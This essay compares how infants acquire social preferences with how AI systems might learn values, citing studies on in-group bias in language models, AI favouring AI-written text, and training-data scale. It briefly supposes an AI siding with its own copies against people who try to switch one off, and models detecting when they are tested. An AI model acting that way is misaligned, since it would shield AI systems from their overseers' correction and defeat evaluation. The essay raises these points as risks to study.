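Language models have already learned something like in-group preference without anyone building it in, as one would expect, since they are trained on text by people who favor their own groups. In a December 2024 study, Tiancheng Hu, Yara Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" and classified the results as positive, negative or neutral. The "We are" sentences were 93% more likely to be positive than the "They are" sentences, which were 115% more likely to be negative. Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained showed both tendencies, as did some with further training.

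The test shows that the model has learned how groups talk, but not whether it would treat anyone worse. People often write "They are" when complaining about somebody, so a model that predicts human sentences will do the same.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on posts by American partisans, which made both tendencies stronger. When they first removed some of the posts that praised the writer's own side or attacked the other, the models became less biased. This simple filtering worked, which is encouraging for designers who want to be selective. Removing only the praise also reduced the hostility. That last result suggests that in models, as perhaps in babies, warmth towards one's own side and coldness towards the other are connected. A developer who filtered out every trace of group loyalty might also remove some of the ordinary warmth in families, teams and neighbourhoods.

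### Whom would a machine count as its own?

In Hu and colleagues' sentences, "we" usually means some group of people. A model might also favour other AI systems. In 2025 Walter Laurito, Jan Kulveit and colleagues had language models choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently tended to choose the one described by AI. Since the AI descriptions might simply have been better, the researchers gave the same choices to a small group of people, who generally favoured the AI-written versions less strongly.

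Even a modest bias of this kind can add up. Suppose three AI systems in a row screen job applications, and each prefers an AI-written letter to an equally good human one by odds of 3 to 2. If their choices are independent, the odds after three rounds are

(3/2)³ = 27 to 8,

so the AI-written letter comes out ahead about 77% of the time.

When language models favour text by other models, the reason may be familiarity rather than solidarity. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own summaries above those by people or other models, and that training a model to recognise its own writing strengthened this preference, which looks like self-favouritism. But the same year Koki Wataoka and colleagues found that models give higher ratings to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A model can easily predict its own writing, and probably that of similar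 models too. Research on faces suggests something similar about babies, who look longer at the kind of face they know, a preference that can resemble loyalty to a group.

Even if the more mundane explanation is right, the applicant who wrote her own letter is still at a disadvantage. But in that case developers could try to fix the problem by training models on judgments that reward good but unfamiliar writing.

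Building in a similarity bias on purpose would raise the harder question of which features should count. *How Do Similarity Cues Shape Children’s Social Preference Inferences?* points out that similarity depends on which features someone compares. For a baby at home, most features pick out the same few people, because the people who feed it also speak its language, eat its food and usually look like it. But the groups an AI system picked out would vary greatly with the features it compared.

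| What the system compares | Who would count as similar | Who would lose out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Style of writing | AI systems, and people who write with their help | People who write unaided |
| Language | Speakers of the languages that dominate its training text | Speakers of most other languages |
| Stated opinions | People who agree with its trained outlook | People who don't |
| How it came to exist | Other AI systems, especially copies of itself | All humans |

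The last row is the most worrying. Developers may train many copies of a system together on tasks that reward cooperation. If the system also had a built-in liking for whatever was familiar or similar, that liking would most obviously extend to its copies. A rule to side with those who help its own kind could then lead it to side against people who try to switch off a copy.

A designer could avoid this by building the machine to favour humans, whether or not they resemble it. The machine would then have to recognise humans, which is hard for the many AI systems that interact with people mainly through text. Text that a person writes with a chatbot's help looks much like text from a chatbot alone.

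## Where the comparison between infants and AI breaks down

A baby's situation differs from a language model's in many ways. For example, a baby never has to work out from text alone who is human. These differences matter most for premise (3), that an AI learning human values needs whatever humans need to acquire them.

### The only working example

The best case for premise (3) is that humans are the only learners we know of that reliably acquire human values. Alex Turner imagines an alien whose species solved the alignment problem by training protein computers. The alien has forgotten exactly how, but it leaves behind a few billion of the computers. AI safety researchers would presumably rush to study them. Turner's point is that we already have these computers: they are people. Some mechanism must cause a person to care about a friend or a dog, whereas one that a theorist proposes for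 an imaginary machine may not work at all.

Children are a working example of value learning, which is a good reason to study them but not enough to establish premise (3). Their success shows that one method works, but not which parts of it are necessary. Someone who had only ever seen wooden boats could learn a lot from them and still wrongly conclude that every boat needs wood.

Humans also don't reliably turn out kind. Some people are cruel, and many who are decent among equals behave badly once nobody can stop them. A very capable AI system might be in a position more like that of an unchecked ruler than an ordinary neighbour. Defenders of the human example reply that the variation is useful, because researchers might find out what makes some people kinder and strengthen it in a machine. Picking the kindest of 1,000 people takes only log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits of selection, so much more improvement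 may be possible.

But kindness in ordinary life may be a poor guide to how someone would use power. Suppose the two correlate at 0.3. The kindest of 1,000 people is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average in kindness, so her expected conduct with power is only

0.3 × 3.2 ≈ 1

standard deviation above average. Nobody knows the real correlation. Parents are a more encouraging example, since they have almost complete power over their babies and mostly use it to look after them.

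People also behave well partly because of the society around them. According to *Alignment is social*, the fundamental alignment challenge of human societies is getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. A shopkeeper who gives the right change may be honest, but he also has a reputation to protect. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions don't yet constrain AI systems in this way. Copying whatever is inside a baby's head would leave out these constraints, so an AI system would need institutions of its own or firmer motives than most people have.

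### Judging before talking

If infants favour helpers, they do so before they can understand stories about helping. An early bias could be useful to them because nobody can yet tell them whom to trust. A language model has already learned from an enormous number of descriptions of people helping each other before anyone asks it about helpers. This weakens the case for building a bias towards helpers over hinderers into the model.

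Toddlers feel distress when they hear crying, which helps them care about what the words "it hurts" describe. An AI model learns the words without that distress, which may strengthen the case for building in a motive to care.

The difference in order also makes it hard to give babies and models the same test. A language model has probably trained on many accounts of the 2007 paper on the hill paradigm. If a researcher describes two blocks and a hill, the model could pick the Helper because it has learned how the story usually goes, which a baby can't do. An unpublished scene would be fairer, but a written description would still have to use words such as "struggles" or "pushes", which give the model much of the interpretation that a baby has to work out for itself.

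### A hundred million words and 33 trillion tokens

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, set the limit for the competition's main track at 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) cites an estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates from the same research to a range of 100 million to 1 billion.

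By comparison, DeepSeek (2026) trained V4-Pro, the larger of its two V4 models, on 33 trillion tokens. If four tokens make about three words, as they typically do in English, that is about 25 trillion words. Using the BabyLM limit for the child, the ratio is

25 × 10¹² / 10⁸ = 250,000.

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) estimates that a young child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month. Even at the higher rate, a child would need about two million years to hear as many words as V4-Pro was trained on. A six-month-old in the hill paradigm has heard at most about six million words and understood very few of them.

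An innate prior that worked the same way from birth could explain why children evidently get much more out of each word than models do. It would be a weaker explanation for why children's word learning speeds up over the first years. The same paper found this acceleration in children, while models got constant proportional returns from more data, even when they trained on speech addressed to children. Children may speed up because their brains mature, which would count as innate, or because the words they already know help them learn new ones, which would not.

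This much data weakens the case for innate priors in machines, both for values and for the rule about toys on the window sill, as long as the text contains the relevant information.

The comparison counts only words, but babies also learn from faces, voices and touch. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of the language around individual children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. If the words a toddler hears are a poor source of facts about the world, they may also be a poor source of values, and the toddler must be learning much of both from something else.

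Training a model on as much language as a child encounters doesn't reproduce the child's upbringing either. Gul and colleagues report that models trained on the competition's earlier dataset could produce hate speech. A later analysis found that the dataset contained racist and sexualised material, and had more toxic and hateful sentences than the text used to train larger models such as BERT. The organisers have since released a cleaned version.

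### Being looked after

Human infants can't survive without care. In *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?*, Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025) point out that almost all of infants' experience and learning happens within caregiving relationships. They propose that babies who can't yet talk already see caregiving as intimate, altruistic and asymmetric, which is much more than learning that screaming tends to bring a face and then relief. On their view, this understanding helps babies learn how families work in their own culture.

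The evidence is indirect. In one experiment, eight- and nine-month-old babies watched one character copy another's jump while a third spun around. Later, something partly blocked the jumper's path. The babies looked longer when the spinner cleared the way than when the copier did, apparently because they had expected the copier to help.

A language model doesn't get hungry, and nobody has to comfort it before it can learn. If babies come to favour helpers because they depend on help, a language model lacks that reason to favour them. This strengthens the case for deliberately giving an AI system some social motive. It gives little support for making that motive a preference for helpers, which suits someone weak who is looking for protection. A parent's care for a child, as in Hinton's proposal, may be a better motive to copy.

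Gopnik argues that care doesn't fit the usual theories of morality and cooperation, in which independent agents trade off their interests as if under a contract. A father extends his own interests to include his baby's instead of bargaining with the baby. Thomas and colleagues contrast care with dominance. In both relationships, one party has more abilities and resources than the other. Under dominance, the weaker party gives way to the stronger one's goals, whereas a caregiver's greater abilities are the reason to spend effort on the weaker party. A powerful AI system could end up in either relationship with people, and knowing which puppet babies reach for does little to help us make it a caring one.

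Attempts to give small language models something like a caregiver have been disappointing so far. The BabyLM competition once had a separate track in which a teacher model could give the learner feedback. Gul and colleagues have merged it into the main tracks because it attracted too few entries and none did better than the best models trained in the standard way. This is weak evidence about values, because the competition tests language and a program that scores sentences provides very little of what a parent does.

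### Cooperation among rough equals

Human cooperation evolved because it tended to serve the reproductive interests of those who cooperated. In a simple model, doing a favour for someone unrelated pays if

w × b > c,

where c is the cost of the favour, b is the benefit of getting one back, and w is the chance of that happening. Suppose a favour costs 1 and a returned one is worth 3. With a 50% chance of repayment, the expected return is 1.5 and helping pays. With a 1% chance, the expected return is 0.03 and it doesn't. People of roughly equal power can usually repay each other, but they might have little to offer a much more capable machine. An AI system that helped people only for what it got back could lose its reason to help as it became more powerful.

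Human motives can reach well beyond the exchanges that caused them to evolve. People tip waiters in cities they will never visit again, and some give up meat for the sake of animals that can't repay them. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to give an AI similar motives. But evolution also gave people a concern for their own survival, status and children. It can't favour an animal that devotes itself entirely to another species at the expense of its own descendants, whereas developers can at least try to train an AI that puts people first.

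This difference weakens the case for copying human priors as a set, though designers could still choose a few of them. A machine might still acquire the others, because a language model can pick up talk of survival and status from its human-written training text.

### Copies and retraining

Developers can run thousands of copies of a model through the same situation, discard a version that behaves badly and train another, whereas a parent can't raise the same child twice. Developers can discover by trial and error some of what evolution had to supply at birth, which weakens the case for innate priors. This advantage is smaller if the model can detect when it is being tested.

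Copying also makes mistakes more dangerous. Suppose one person in 100 is callous, and a harmful plan needs the agreement of five people chosen independently. The chance that all five are callous is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in ten billion. Now let five copies of one model decide, and suppose there is a 1% chance that training has made that model callous. The chance that all five copies are callous is still about 1%. Whatever priors a model has, it matters more that they are good than it does for any one child.

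An engineered prior is less secure than an instinct because retraining can alter it. DeepSeek has put V4's weights online, so anyone with enough computing power can change them, and the experiments with insecure code showed that a little fine-tuning on one task can change a model's behavior well beyond that task. Developers who hope a built-in prior will make a model's values as stable as a child's would have to show that the prior survives such training.

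### Is pretraining more like evolution or childhood?

All these comparisons depend on which part of an AI system's history corresponds to infancy, and researchers disagree about that. On one view, pretraining is like evolution, because it happens before the model interacts with any user and provides the starting point for training on feedback. Whatever the model acquires in pretraining would then count as innate.

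Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, attacks this comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. His target is the prediction that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human capabilities did after a long period of slow evolution. He points out that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes carry over to the species. Pope assumes that a human brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, which comes to

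2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.3 billion

updates in a generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

Developers train one large model and keep what it has learned. Evolution, in Pope's account, is more like running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and slightly adjusting the starting point. Pope therefore prefers to compare AI training with learning within a human lifetime, and Filan (2023), introducing an interview with him, describes this as shard theory's focus. Critics reply that many animals pass on some of what they learn through teaching and imitation, so the contrast with evolution is less sharp than Pope makes it.

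A simulation discussed in the reviews of *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* evolved the starting weights of neural networks, measuring each network's fitness only after it had spent some time learning. According to one reviewer, evolution didn't teach the networks the task, but they showed signs of having become better at learning. A freshly pretrained language model, by contrast, already contains a great deal of specific knowledge, including what people think of helpers, so in this respect pretraining looks more like childhood than evolution. The simulation is only suggestive, though, and another review says a more realistic one would evolve networks on many tasks before testing how they learn a particular one.

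Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks language models are blank slates in ways that humans aren't, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. If so, pretraining has to supply some of what humans get from evolution as well as some of what they learn in childhood. One could also compare all training to evolution and a single conversation to a lifetime, since a model can learn from what a user tells it and usually loses this when the conversation ends.

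The answer to whether AI systems need innate priors depends on which of these comparisons one accepts.

| What corresponds to childhood | What counts as innate | Does the system need innate priors? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on feedback | Whatever the model learned in pretraining | Yes, but human text already supplies many of them |
| Pretraining and feedback | The architecture, learning rule, reward and starting weights | Yes, as every learner does, but perhaps none about helping |
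| A single conversation | Whatever the model learned in all its training | Yes, including most of its values, because a conversation is too short to teach them |

If pretraining and feedback together correspond to childhood, AI researchers take the place of evolution, because they choose what the learner starts with. Whether the learner needs a social prior then depends on how it learns. A language model can learn from text to approve of helping, but a system that learned mainly from rewards might need a social drive in its reward function, as Byrnes proposes.

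If a model consistently sides with the Helper because of what it learned in pretraining, someone who likens pretraining to evolution will call the preference innate, while someone who likens it to childhood will call it learned. By this report's definition it is learned, because the model had examples of helping to learn from. A developer needs to know whether the preference persists in unfamiliar situations and after further training, and she can test that without choosing between the comparisons.

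### What to borrow from infants

Given these differences, premise (3) has little support as a general requirement, but developers can still draw on child development for training signals to try. For example, good caregivers often try to make the people they care for more capable. A developer could apply this to an AI tutor by rewarding it for what its pupil can do unaided a month later, instead of for how pleased the pupil is at the end of the lesson.

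The order of infant development suggests another experiment. Researchers could train one model to favour helpers in simple animated scenes before it learns from any text, and train a second model on the same scenes afterwards. They could then fine-tune both on insecure code and compare how much their conduct deteriorates. Giving the same fine-tuning to a third model that was never trained on the scenes would show whether the scenes made any difference. If the third model's conduct deteriorated no more than the others', developers would have no reason to use the scenes, even if children turned out to need an early preference for helpers.
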